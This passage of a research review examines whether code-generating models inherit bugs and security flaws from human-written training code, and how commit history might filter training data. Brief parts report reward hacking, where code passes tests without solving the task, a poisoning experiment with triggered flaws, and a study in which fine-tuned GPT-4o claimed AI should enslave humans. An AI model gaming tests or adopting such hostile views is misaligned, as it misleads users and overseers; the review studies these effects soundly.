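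*An Exploratory Study on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Secure Code Generation* (2024) avoided the problem of a shared tool by training on code from commits that fixed vulnerabilities and scoring the output with CodeQL. After training, CodeLlama wrote more secure code for nine of the 11 kinds of weakness covered in C and ten of the 11 in C++. The comparison was with the original model, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra training in C and C++.

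### Changing the share of vulnerable examples

Comparing a dataset with its cleaned version gives only two data points, too few to show how the output rate changes as the flaw becomes more common. Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, tested eight rates on a much smaller scale. They presented the work as a study of attackers who tamper with training data, but it also tests whether the error rate in the output follows the rate in the training data.

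They started with fewer than 700 short Python examples, all secure, each with a description. They replaced the secure code with a vulnerable version in 5 to 40 of these and left the descriptions unchanged, which made the mistake more common without making the tasks harder. They did this separately for three groups of vulnerabilities and fine-tuned three small models on each dataset, for 72 experiments in total. Several of the researchers then read the output themselves instead of relying on a scanner.

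Models trained without vulnerable examples wrote no vulnerable code in response to the 100 test descriptions. The share of vulnerable outputs generally rose as the researchers added vulnerable examples to the training data. It reached about 81% in the worst case, when 5.8% of the training examples were vulnerable.

The paper notes that 81% is more than thirteen times the 5.8% share of vulnerable examples in the training data, but the two percentages have different denominators. The 5.8% is a share of all training examples, including many unrelated to security, while the 81% is a share of answers to requests chosen because they could lead to that kind of vulnerability. A test of rate matching would compare the 81% with how often similar training descriptions came with vulnerable code.

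We can use the paper's counts to estimate what share of the relevant training examples were vulnerable. Two of the groups have 73 examples each, and the test set uses 33 from each. That leaves 40 per group, which is also the largest number of vulnerable examples the researchers used, so at the highest setting nearly every relevant training example in those groups was probably vulnerable. The third group has 109 examples, 34 of them in the test set. That leaves 75, so the vulnerable share there would have been about 53%. By these estimates, 81% is at most about one and a half times the relevant share.

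The next table makes the same estimate for the datasets with 20 vulnerable examples, which were 2.9% of the training data.

| Kind of vulnerability | Estimated share of similar examples | CodeBERT output | CodeT5+ output | Seq2Seq output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked user input | 27% | 12% | 41% | 9% |
| Insecure configuration | 50% | 27% | 36% | 9% |
| Weak data protection | 50% | 33% | 33% | 6% |

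In most cases the models wrote vulnerable code less often than these shares would predict. CodeT5+ was the exception for unchecked user input. The estimates are rough because each group combines several kinds of weakness, so some examples counted as similar weren't very similar.

The choice of model affected the results almost as much as the share of vulnerable examples. Seq2Seq, an older design with no pretraining, was much worse at writing code and picked up fewer of the vulnerabilities. CodeT5+ has only 220 million parameters, so none of these models is much like a modern coding assistant. But the experiment shows that increasing the share of training examples with a mistake can make a model write that mistake more often, even when the tasks stay the same.

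It also suggests that replacing bad code might work better than deleting it. When Cotroneo and colleagues used no vulnerable examples, every risky description in the training set came with a secure solution. Deleting a flagged function, as Improta and colleagues did, also removes its description, so the model has fewer chances to learn what to write for descriptions like it. Nobody compared the two approaches. Also, with only 100 test descriptions, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

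### One clear difference in five prompts

Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, compared a full dataset with a cleaned one, much as Improta and colleagues did, but their test was far too small to show whether error rates in the output match those in the training data. They ran the security scanner Bandit on 113,811 Python functions, and it flagged about 6%, fewer than the 10–15% they had expected. They then fine-tuned one copy of CodeT5 on all the functions and another on only the unflagged ones.

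The two models each received five prompts, three times each, and gave the same answer to a given prompt every time. Most of the answers were too broken to assess for security. For example, when asked for a function that runs a command, the model trained on everything wrote the same check dozens of times but never wrote code to run the command.

The two models differed clearly on only one request, which was to look up a user in a database. The model trained on all the data inserted the username directly into the query, which allowed SQL injection. The other model safely used a placeholder, but its code repeated the username condition many times and needed corrections before it would run. Xia and Alalfi describe their evidence as weak, and a single usable comparison could easily have gone the other way by chance.

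### A larger test with broken files

In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining Llama 3.1 8B on 50 billion tokens, 16% of which were code. They changed the code between runs and kept the other text, the amount of training and the settings the same.

In one comparison, 9.7% of the Python files in a subset of The Stack v2 didn't compile and were removed. This is much higher than the 0.84% of functions that were broken in the other experiment, but that rate is for short, documented functions rather than files. The compile check also used Python 3.10, so it would reject many working programs written for Python 2.

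| Python files used | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| All files | 36.9% | 31.4% |
| Only files that compile | 37.9% | 31.1% |
| Also without files that scored poorly for style and code quality | 39.5% | 33.2% |

HumanEval+ has the same exercises with stricter tests. One percentage point is fewer than two of the 164 exercises, so removing the broken files made little difference by the end of training. Fujii and colleagues got much larger gains when they had another model rewrite the files rather than only removing some. Rewriting raised the HumanEval score to 54.0%, but the rewritten code also contained what the other model had learned about programming.

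These scores measure how often the model solved an exercise, so they don't show whether it made fewer syntax errors after the cleaning. A model could make fewer mistakes of one kind and more of another, and still get the same score.

### What the published links rest on

A survey of the literature can make the evidence for inheritance look stronger than it is. Of the 114 papers that He and colleagues reviewed, 67 reported some link between a problem in training data and a problem in generated code. They sorted 101 such links into 12 groups but didn't count how many rest on an experiment and how many on an author's interpretation.

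The 12 groups of papers give a partial answer. Ten groups include at least one experiment that changed the training data, but in two of those ten, the only such experiment changed several properties at once, so it can't show which one mattered. The other two groups have no such experiment. One covers the reproduction of copyrighted or private material. The other covers poorly structured code and contains a single paper, whose authors measured problems in the output and suggested public code as the cause.

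Ten papers connect vulnerable training code with vulnerable output, but an experiment in one of them doesn't make the link causal in the others. Jahanshahi and Mockus's search of The Stack v2 didn't examine any model's output, and Asare and colleagues tested Copilot's output without examining its training data. In the experiment, researchers planted malicious examples, and the model reproduced them when given a particular trigger. This shows that a model can learn a planted flaw, but ordinary bugs don't come with a trigger.

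The review also cites Fujii and colleagues' experiment as evidence that removing files that don't compile improves correctness, although removing them made little difference by the end of training.

*Broken by Default* (2026) is a recent example of a paper that infers a link between errors in the training data and errors in the output. The models it tested often wrote C code that reserved memory without guarding against overflow. A program typically multiplies the number of items by their size to work out how much memory it needs. If the result is too large for the computer to represent, the number wraps around and the program reserves too little. The paper argues that models learned this mistake because most C code on the internet lacks the check. As support, it cites the finding that asking for secure code had no measurable effect on these tasks.

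The explanation is plausible, but repeated failures alone can't confirm it. The missing check matters only for unusually large inputs, so a model could also omit it because nothing in the task draws attention to such inputs. A direct test would be to fine-tune two copies of the same model on C code that differs only in whether it includes the check.

### Effects outside coding

Training on insecure code can also change how a model behaves in ordinary conversation. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote vulnerable code without warning the user. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful or hostile answers to these questions.

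In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code didn't produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The vulnerable code alone therefore can't explain the change, which seems to depend on what the code implies about the assistant. In the original examples, the assistant was putting users at risk without telling them.

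The training set was also very different from ordinary public code, where most examples are fine and most mistakes are accidental. All 6,000 examples were insecure, and they came in a short stage at the end of training. The result therefore doesn't imply that the few percent of flawed code in an ordinary pretraining set would have the same effect.

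## Do current models make the same kinds of mistakes as people?

The mistakes of current models only partly resemble those of people. Older models mostly made the same kinds of mistakes as people, but in very different proportions. In a small test of a 2026 model, ordinary defects were similar in kind to those in human code and about as common, but security flaws were more common. Models also make some mistakes that rarely appear in human commits. Later training can remove some human mistakes and leave others in place.

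### The same functions, written twice

The largest comparisons come from a single group. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compares 507,044 Python and Java functions from nearly 17,000 GitHub projects with versions that three models wrote from each function's description and first line. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) adds 280,518 C functions. It uses the same Python and Java functions as the first paper, so it isn't independent confirmation of it.

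The researchers used Pylint for Python, PMD for Java and Clang-Tidy for C to look for defects, and Semgrep to look for security flaws. All four tools search code for suspicious patterns without running it. The table shows the share of functions with at least one warning. The OpenAI model was GPT-3.5 for Python and Java, and gpt-oss-20B for C.

| | People | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder 33B | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B |
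|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python defects | 55% | 39% | 61% | 62% |
| Java defects | 34% | 35% | 70% | 27% |
| C defects | 46% | 42% | 49% | 46% |
| Python security | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java security | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C security | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

People and models can get similar numbers of warnings for quite different mistakes. Nearly half of the defect warnings in human Python code were for using parts of an object that its author had marked as internal, which programmers often do on purpose. For all three models, the most common Python warning was for a function parameter that was never used. Pylint found about 27,000 of these in the human code, 33,000 in GPT-3.5's and 213,000 in Qwen's. In Java, the most common warning for people was overly complicated control flow, while DeepSeek-Coder's most common warnings included leftover debugging messages. The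 warnings were most alike in C, where people, gpt-oss and Qwen had the same five most common ones, though in different proportions.

The experiment probably caused some of these differences. The programmers could see the whole project, while the models saw only a description and one line of code. Suppose the shop's program had a function that began `def is_free(total, customer)`, with the description "Return whether delivery is free". A model can't tell what `customer` is for, so it may well ignore it. A programmer given the same two lines might also ignore it, but the researchers didn't test this.

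The security warnings also differed. Semgrep warned of command injection, where text from a user can run as a system command, 2,243 times in the human Python code and 13,419 times in GPT-3.5's. Failure to check for unusual conditions was more common in the human code, with 13,157 warnings compared with 1,539 for GPT-3.5. In Java, there were 14 path traversal warnings for people and 4 for Qwen, but 2,886 for GPT-3.5 and 3,738 for DeepSeek-Coder. The people and models were all writing the same functions, so the difficulty of the task can't fully explain these differences.

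This doesn't rule out inheritance, because the human functions in the comparison aren't the models' training data. The Python and Java functions are documented code from popular projects. Models also learn from tutorials, forum answers and abandoned programs, where shortcuts and debugging messages are probably more common.

Human C code also got more buffer overflow warnings than the models' code per function, but not per line. Semgrep gave 29,164 warnings for the human code and between 14,231 and 22,454 for each model's. The human functions averaged 26 lines and the models' only 7 to 15, so the rate per 1,000 lines was about 4 warnings for people and for Qwen, 5.5 for gpt-oss and 8.5 for DeepSeek-Coder. Counting per line is fairer if the models' functions are shorter because they leave out part of the job, and otherwise counting per function is fairer. Improta and colleagues think the models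 often left out error handling and unusual cases, but they didn't test whether any of the functions worked.

The main weakness of this kind of analysis is that the tools are unlikely to flag mistakes that look like ordinary code, such as the shop's `total > 50`. Missing code can also look safe. DeepSeek-Coder returned nothing for 19,612 of the Python functions, and 16% of Qwen's C functions were empty or invalid, which partly explains Qwen's low rate of security warnings. The researchers also left out warnings about missing imports because they had taken each function out of its project, so a function that relied on a nonexistent package could pass as clean.

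### A newer model's profile

Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, on 600 of the functions.

| | Defects: people | Defects: Claude | Security: people | Security: Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 62.0% | 63.0% | 15.5% | 28.0% |
| Java | 57.5% | 64.5% | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| C | 72.0% | 68.5% | 40.0% | 46.5% |

Claude's code had 933 defects and the human code had 947. The mix of defect types was also similar, and Claude's code didn't have the older models' excess of unused code. Claude's functions were almost as long as the human ones in Python and Java, and about four fifths as long in C. The difference in security was statistically clear in Python, borderline in C and not significant in Java. Command injection again accounted for part of the difference, with 26 warnings in Claude's Python code and 8 in the human code.

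These functions were not typical, because the researchers had chosen tasks on which at least two of the older models had each produced three or more warnings, with at least one type in common. This selection makes any model with similar weaknesses look worse than people. Claude shared those weaknesses, triggering the same type of warning as the older models on 62.8% of the tasks, so its security gap may be smaller on ordinary code. The completion experiments on historical bugs had the opposite bias, since they used only places where people had gone wrong.

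The similarity in ordinary defects may also be misleading. The human functions come from public collections, and Claude may have memorized some of them, which would make its code look more human. Using functions written after Claude's training cutoff would avoid this problem.

### Mistakes that rarely reach a commit

A model asked to calculate shipping costs might begin its program with `import eu_shipping_rates`, although no such package exists. The name sounds right because real packages have similar names. Programmers misremember names too, but the program stops with an error the first time they run it, so the mistake seldom gets into a commit. An attacker could also publish a harmful package under the invented name.

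Cotroneo and colleagues suggest that categories designed for human mistakes may not suit AI-written code, partly because models can refer to libraries that don't exist. Tufano, Pepe and colleagues (2026), in *Developers and Generative AI*, similarly advise programmers to check for errors that people rarely make but models often do. Neither group measured how common these errors are.

Another example is code that passes a test without solving the problem. Suppose the shop's tests check that delivery is free on an order of 60 euros but not on one of 40. The line `free = total == 60` passes both tests, although it would charge for delivery on an order of 70. Programmers under pressure have also written code just to pass a test. But a programmer usually has some interest in whether the shop works, while training that rewards only passing tests rewards this line as much as a real solution.

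Wu and colleagues had to close a loophole of this kind when they built their benchmark of known vulnerabilities. Many of the security tests they started with checked the program's text instead of running it, so a solution could sometimes pass by including the right comments. They rewrote the tests, then pasted the lines of each real fix into the vulnerable code as comments and made sure that it still failed. This shows that the original tests were open to cheating, but not how often a model would have cheated.

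Inheritance from human commits doesn't fully explain mistakes like these. A model can't copy an invented package name that appears in none of those commits, although it may have learned the naming pattern from them. The small model fine-tuned on Python functions also made far more syntax errors than its training data contained. Current agents can run their code, so they should catch most syntax errors and missing packages, but running it won't reveal mistakes that cause no visible failure.

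### What training on tests leaves behind

Instruction tuning moves a model away from its pretraining data by training it on selected answers instead of whatever programmers committed. If nearly all of those answers use safe database queries, the model should write unsafe ones less often than they appear on GitHub. Reinforcement learning on tests can move it further from that data, because the model learns from its own attempts and loses reward for mistakes that the tests catch.

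Suppose that after pretraining, 60% of a model's attempts at a task are correct, 20% have a bug that the tests catch, and 20% work but have a vulnerability that no test covers. If the developers keep only the attempts that pass and train the model to match them, the bug will disappear, the share of correct attempts will rise to 75%, and the share with the vulnerability will rise to 25%.

A standard formula for reinforcement learning gives the same result. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With a penalty of strength β, the best possible new model gives attempt x the probability

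P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) · e^(r(x)/β),

where r(x) is the reward. Two attempts with the same reward keep their old ratio. Correct and vulnerable solutions both pass the tests, so they remain at three to one, exactly as pretraining left them.

Real training also changes a model's habits across tasks, which can help or hurt. A model that learns to check its inputs because some tests require it may do so elsewhere too. But a security check can also make an attempt less likely to pass the tests. Suppose half of the attempts include such a check, and 70% of those pass, compared with 90% of the rest. Then 56% of the passing attempts have no check, so the training would favor leaving it out.

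Developers can directly reward a model for writing secure code. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) does this with a second model that looks for vulnerabilities. After this training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote code about as secure as that of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the two larger models did better on a measure of both security and whether the code works.

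Further training on secure examples has had mixed effects. Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, tested fine-tuning and three kinds of prompt in ten security-related scenarios, on models that included GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. They checked the code with CodeQL. Fine-tuning worked best. The paper reports an average reduction of about 80%, but doesn't make clear whether that is relative to the original code or to the best kind of prompt. Every method removed SQL injection completely. Missing input checks were harder to fix, and some repairs introduced new weaknesses, often in the code meant to clean up the input.

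Security training can also affect whether the code works. In *SecPI* (2026), it made QwQ 32B, a model trained with reinforcement learning, worse at ordinary programming problems, but it improved a similar model that had learned from another model's answers instead. *Secure-Instruct* (2025) reports that after an earlier kind of security training, only 7.1% of CodeLlama-7B's answers were both working and secure, a smaller share than before. The model did better than the original when trained on *Secure-Instruct*'s own examples instead.

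All of these experiments added training specifically about security. To find out how ordinary reinforcement learning affects a model's mistakes, researchers would have to compare the same model's mistakes before and after it, including those the tests don't catch. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for a current model.

### Current models write working code with old weaknesses

The results for current models are what we would expect if training had improved the behavior that tests check much more than it improved security. The six models that Wu and colleagues tested wrote working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but working code that was also secure in only 16.4% to 25.1%. The tasks were deliberately difficult, and without results from before reinforcement learning, we can't tell how much of the gap reinforcement learning caused.

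Each vulnerability appeared in three tasks of increasing size: writing a function, a whole file and a larger part of the project. In bigger tasks, the code was less likely to work but no less secure. Agents that took more steps didn't write more secure code. Even the best model succeeded at all three sizes for only 12% of the vulnerabilities, and a model that avoided a flaw in one task often wrote it in another. This inconsistency suggests that the models often had the necessary knowledge but didn't use it. Sun and colleagues similarly conclude that a model's skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities is separate from how securely it writes code.

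The agents almost never avoided a weakness when doing so required a rule missing from the task description, such as who is allowed to see a record. This looks like a difficulty that people share, although an experienced programmer might ask about the rule, and the agents had nobody to ask.

### AI-written code in the next training set

Models' mistakes now also enter the public code that later models will learn from. The most careful recent estimate for commits comes from *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026), which scanned 5,682 GitHub repositories behind widely used software packages. The share of commits with an explicit AI marker, such as a line naming Claude Code as co-author, rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. AI Focus' *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026) puts the figure at roughly 5% of all public GitHub commits in March 2026, but explains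 its method in less detail.

The true share is higher, because many AI-written commits have no marker. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in an archive copy from October 2025. A search for the agent's own account would have found only 3.3% of them. OpenAI's Codex left traces in 843 commits, although another dataset lists 814,522 of its pull requests. Searching for the names of AI tools overcounts, because most mentions don't describe a programmer using the tool for development work. Tufano and colleagues read 933 promising mentions of Copilot and found that only 281 did.

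AI use is also very uneven across repositories. In the scan of widely used packages, ten repositories accounted for 41% of the marked commits, and the typical active repository had none. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that 15% to 19% of GitHub projects showed traces of coding agents in October 2025. Research cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) puts the estimate at 22% to 29% by February 2026.

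In the newest figure, Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) found an AI marker on 17.8% of 1,990 public pull requests sampled in late November. This is only a rough guide, because the report updates automatically and gives inconsistent information about some of the smaller agents. It also can't be compared directly with the 5% for commits, because a pull request can include many commits and some agents mark only commits or only pull requests.

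The share of AI-written code in a training set depends on when the code was collected. The Stack v3 dates from August 2025, when fewer than 1 in 200 commits to the widely used packages had a marker of AI use, and much of its code is older than that. It should therefore be mostly human-written, apart from AI suggestions that programmers accepted without saying so. A crawl from late 2026 will contain more AI-written code, possibly more than the commit counts suggest, because AI commits may be larger. In a small sample, Khosravani and Mockus found that commits by the agent OpenHands added a median of 52 lines, compared with 28 for human commits in the same projects.

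They also looked for signs that AI commits introduce more bugs. For each bug that a person fixed, they checked whether an AI had made the previous commit to the same file. This happened only 0.33 to 0.56 times as often as expected from the AI's share of all commits, which they take as evidence that AI commits don't introduce more bugs than human ones.

But this ratio would tend to be below 1 even if AI and human commits were equally buggy. Suppose a project has 1,000 human commits, then adopts an agent and adds 500 AI commits and 500 more human ones. The AI has made 25% of all commits. If human bug fixes are spread evenly over the human commits, only a third of them come after the agent arrived, and about half of those follow an AI commit. So about 17% of the fixes follow an AI commit, and dividing that by the AI's 25% share of commits gives a ratio of 0.67. The comparison also leaves out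 bugs that an AI fixed, and many bugs in recent commits won't be found for years.

AI-written commits make it harder to study what code models inherit from people. If a new model's errors resemble those in public code from 2026, the model may have learned them from code that an earlier model wrote. Researchers who want a human baseline will need code from before AI coding tools became common, or reliable records of who wrote each commit.

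## Can commit history be used to filter or reweight training data?

Perhaps, but settling the question would require training a code model on data filtered by commit history and counting the bugs it writes, and nobody seems to have published such a test. Choosing the newest version of each file still looks worthwhile because it takes almost no effort. So does training on small sets of carefully checked security fixes, which has helped models avoid the weaknesses those fixes cover. Dropping every commit that SZZ links to a bug looks less promising, because it would discard a lot of good code and miss every bug that nobody has found.

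### Replace, drop, mask, weight or label

| Option | Effect on the delivery bug in `shipping.py` | Kind of corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a file with its later fixed version | The November version takes the place of an older copy | Snapshot |
| Keep the newest version when deduplicating | The same, if the versions form one group | Snapshot, or a history of whole files |
| Drop files or commits traced to bugs | The corpus loses the buggy file, or the March commit | Either |
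| Mask the lines that a fix removed | The model reads `free = total > 50` but doesn't train on predicting it | Either |
| Weight by estimated bug risk | The buggy version counts for less | Either |
| Label buggy and fixed versions | The model trains to prefer `>=` to `>` here | History, which has both versions |

Dropping, masking and weighting all change the training loss in a similar way. Give each example i a weight wᵢ, and let mᵢₜ be 1 if token t of that example counts toward the loss and 0 if it doesn't. The loss is then

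L = −Σᵢ wᵢ Σₜ mᵢₜ log P(xᵢₜ | earlier tokens in example i).

Ordinary pretraining sets every w and m to 1. Setting wᵢ to 0 drops example i, and setting m to 0 for one line masks that line.

One simple method is to weight each example by wᵢ = 1 − rᵢ, where rᵢ is the estimated chance that it contains a bug. Suppose 30 of 100 similar files mistakenly use `>` and the other 70 correctly use `>=`. If rᵢ is 0.6 for the buggy files and 0.1 for the correct ones, the buggy files count as 30 × 0.4 = 12 and the correct ones as 70 × 0.9 = 63. A model that fits the weighted data perfectly would write the bug 16% of the time instead of 30%. But if rᵢ were 0.3 for all 100 files, the rate would stay at 30%. Weighting helps only if buggy code gets a lower weight than correct code in similar contexts. Giving all C code a low weight, for example, would teach the model less C without making the C it writes any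 safer.

Masking buggy lines requires finding the commit that fixed the bug, but not the one that introduced it. Software can search older versions and copies of the code for the lines that the fix removed. Many fixing commits also include unrelated changes, so a few good lines may be masked by mistake, but this does much less harm than dropping a good file.

When a fix only adds lines, such as a missing check, though, there is no buggy line to mask, and the model still learns to omit the check. One remedy would be to mask the first token after the place where the check belongs, since that is where the model learns to skip it. Masking a buggy line also leaves it in the context, so the model still learns to write code that follows from the bug.

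### Which version to keep

Replacing files in a snapshot is complicated because a file can have several successors. In the sample of The Stack v2 that Jahanshahi and Mockus examined, 788,059 file versions had a total of 1.46 million newer versions, because different projects had changed the same file in different ways. The dataset builder needs a rule for choosing one, and then has to repeat the search for newer versions, since the chosen one may have been replaced too. Jahanshahi and Mockus suggest applying all the updates, not just those that look like bug fixes, because the keyword search for fixes misses some.

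The newest version can contain new bugs. Jahanshahi and Mockus argue that few bug fixes cause new problems, so updating should improve the data overall. That is reasonable for commits that only fix bugs, but the newest version also includes recently added features, and people have had little time to find the bugs in those. A cautious builder could take a version that is a year or two old and apply only the later fixes, as maintainers of long-term support releases do. This would be harder to automate because a fix may depend on other changes.

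Which file versions to keep in a commit-history corpus depends on what the model has to predict. If it trains on whole past files, Chopra recommends deduplicating across versions and keeping the newest. If it trains on changes, Chopra recommends keeping every version and computing the loss only on the changed lines. About nine tenths of a changed file is carried over from the previous version, so computing the loss on the whole file would mostly train the model to copy. StarCoder, the predecessor of StarCoder2, mostly avoided this by training on a window of up to 32 lines around each change.

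In a corpus of changes, the November fix is a good example as it stands, because the bug is in the context and the model has to predict the repair. The March commit is the one to drop or mask. Dropping it wouldn't remove the bug from the corpus entirely, since the June commit still has the buggy line in its context.

Keeping the newest versions of code usually keeps the fixes that SWE-bench uses as answers. If a builder deletes every version that contains one of these fixes and then keeps the newest of the rest, the model can train on the buggy version from before the fix. Chopra inferred this from how the deduplication works and did not run the two steps together.

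### How many bugs would a filter remove?

Suppose a history corpus has 1,000,000 commits and 10% of them introduce a bug. A tracing tool finds 60% of those commits (its recall), and half of the commits it flags do introduce a bug (its precision). It therefore flags 120,000 commits, of which 60,000 introduce a bug and 60,000 are good. Dropping all the flagged commits leaves 880,000, of which 40,000 introduce a bug, so the bug rate falls from 10% to about 4.5%.

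The next table repeats the calculation with the measured accuracy of SZZ and its successors. The last column assumes that programmers have fixed only half of the bugs and that no tool can trace the other half.

| Tracing method | Recall | Precision | Good commits lost | Bug rate left | Bug rate left if half the bugs are unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 60% | 50% | 60,000 | 4.5% | 7.4% |
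| Original SZZ, Linux | 58% | 42% | 80,000 | 4.9% | 7.6% |
| R-SZZ, GitHub | 57% | 66% | 29,000 | 4.7% | 7.5% |
| AgentSZZ, Linux | 71% | 79% | 19,000 | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Original SZZ, including errors in finding fixes | 46% | 21% | 175,000 | 6.9% | 8.6% |
| Perfect tracing | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0% | 5.3% |

(In the last column's case, each method would lose half as many good commits.)

The fifth row is probably closest to what plain SZZ would do on ordinary repositories. It uses the error rates that Herbold and colleagues found in Apache projects, where only half of the supposed fixes were genuine and the search missed a fifth of the real ones. At those rates, the filter would discard 175,000 good commits to remove 46,000 bad ones.

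Filtering with R-SZZ leaves almost the same bug rate as filtering with the original SZZ but discards about a third as many good commits. Better precision mainly keeps more good code in the training data, and removing more bugs takes better recall. But if half the bugs are still unfixed, even perfect tracing lowers the bug rate only to 5.3%, so those bugs would limit the filter more than tracing errors do.

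Nobody knows what share of bugs remains undiscovered, but it must be higher in recent code. If vulnerabilities last as long as Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated, only about 22% of those that programmers eventually fix are fixed within a year. A filter based on commit history would therefore remove a larger share of old mistakes than of new ones, and recent commits would look cleaner than they are.

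### Estimating risk without a fix

Reverts are the most direct evidence that a commit was a mistake. Git's default revert message names the commit it undoes, so that commit can be identified without tracing the history. But reverts are rare. Amit and Feitelson, in *Corrective Commit Probability*, found that programmers reverted only 0.2% of commits in a large sample of GitHub projects. Programmers also revert changes for reasons other than bugs.

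Code that has lasted for years without a fix is less likely to contain the kind of bug that people find. With exponentially distributed lifetimes and a mean of 1,501 days, about 30% of vulnerabilities last more than five years. So if a new function has a 1% chance of containing one, and five years pass without a fix, the chance falls to about 0.3%. This works only if people use and examine the code, so five years without a fix is very weak evidence in an abandoned project. However, old code is more likely to use outdated functions such as `md5`.

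Code review is hard to use as a signal. The commit data in *Seed-Coder* records whether a change was merged, but every bug in a project that requires review got past a reviewer. The reviewers' discussions might be more informative than the approval itself.

Just-in-time defect prediction estimates a commit's risk when a programmer makes it. The usual inputs include the size of the change, how many files it touches, how often those files have changed before, and how much experience the author has with them. Unlike SZZ, it can flag a commit whose bug nobody has found. But it usually learns from SZZ's labels, so it can only find commits that resemble those SZZ would flag, including those SZZ would flag by mistake.

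Filtering by commit size could also remove a great deal of code. In a typical repository in Chopra's random sample, the tenth of commits with the most new text contained 78% of all the new text. A filter that dropped the largest tenth as too risky would leave the model with many small edits and little substantial new code. Filtering by author experience would similarly discard the work of newcomers, most of which is presumably fine. Commit size and author experience are therefore better suited to reweighting training data than to filtering it.

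A model can also estimate risk from the code itself. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* trained an 8-billion-parameter model to detect vulnerabilities, using vulnerable code and fixes from real commits. Across four test sets, it had an average precision of 59% and a recall of 81%. The precision depends on how much of the test code was vulnerable. If half of it was, those scores imply that the detector also flagged about 56% of the safe code. At that rate, in a corpus where 3% of the functions are vulnerable, only about 4% of the functions it flagged would be vulnerable. The researchers built it for the narrower job of scoring answers to prompts likely to cause one known type of weakness.

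### Penalizing projects that fix their bugs

Another idea is to avoid projects where a high share of commits fix bugs. Amit and Feitelson estimated this share in 7,557 active GitHub projects. The median was 20%, but it was below 6% in the lowest tenth of projects and at least 39% in the highest tenth. The estimates were stable from year to year, so they reflect something lasting about each project.

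A high share of bug-fix commits can mean that a project has many bugs or that its developers are good at finding them. Amit and Feitelson compared very popular projects with others from the same organization, assuming that the popular projects' code was unlikely to be worse. At Apache, bug fixes made up 37% of commits in the popular projects and 26% in the rest. At Google, the figures were 32% and 25%. The share was also 25% in projects with the most tests and 20% in those with the fewest. When a project's core developers left, the share fell by five percentage points, presumably because fewer people were looking for bugs.

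A filter that avoided projects with many fixes would therefore remove some of the best-tested code on GitHub. But Amit and Feitelson estimate that differences in bug finding raise the share of commits that fix bugs by only about 30%, while the top and bottom tenths of projects differ sixfold. Code quality and task difficulty also matter. For example, files with a "FIXME" comment had more than twice the average share of bug fixes.

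The filter would also change the mix of subjects and languages. Bug fixes made up 26% of commits in projects labeled "security" and 19% in those labeled "wordpress". They were more common in C++ (24%) than in JavaScript (20%). The filtered data would contain less security software and less C++, which could make a model trained on it worse at the tasks where bugs matter most.

Differences in how programmers write commit messages introduce another bias. Amit and Feitelson's method corrects for its message classifier's error rate, and for about 12% of the projects they first examined, the correction gave an impossible estimate below zero. Some of those projects weren't in English or weren't really software, but many just had very short messages. The median was 27 characters, about an eighth of the length in the sample used to check the classifier. A filter that relied on messages would rate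 a project whose messages all read "Update shipping.py" as cleaner than one whose messages explain each fix.

Comparing commits only within the same project would reduce these biases. For instance, the filter could flag the riskiest 5% of each project's commits instead of the riskiest 5% overall. Each project would then keep the same share of its commits, no matter how many bugs it fixes or documents.

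### Are files that nobody changed worse?

Jahanshahi and Mockus recommend prioritizing code that programmers have changed a moderate or large number of times. They suspect that unchanged files are lower in quality, but they have no direct evidence of this.

The number of times a file has been revised is probably not a reliable general guide to its quality. A file may be unchanged because it is new, because it does one small job correctly, or because it is a finished example in a tutorial. A file with 30 versions may be well tested, or it may keep breaking. Defect prediction research has often found that frequently changed files have more bugs, partly because each change is another chance to make a mistake.

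Dropping unchanged files would also remove more than half of The Stack v2. Their share is only slightly lower in the smaller, more strictly filtered edition, which may suggest that they aren't much worse by the filters' standards. This is weak evidence, because the filters mostly check superficial features and the two editions overlap less than they should.

A fair comparison would match changed and unchanged files by age, language, length and purpose, then run the same new tests on both. Counting known bugs wouldn't work, because a file that nobody uses has no bug reports. Until somebody makes this comparison, giving unchanged files slightly less weight is easier to justify than dropping them.

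### Learning to repair from commits

Researchers have trained models on bug fixes for years, mostly to teach them to repair code. *DeepDebug* (Drain, Clement and colleagues, 2021) collected commits with the word "fix" in the message from 100,000 Python repositories. These were about a fifth of all commits, and the paper describes the data as "extremely noisy". It trained one model to turn the old version of a function into the new one, and another to add bugs by doing the reverse.

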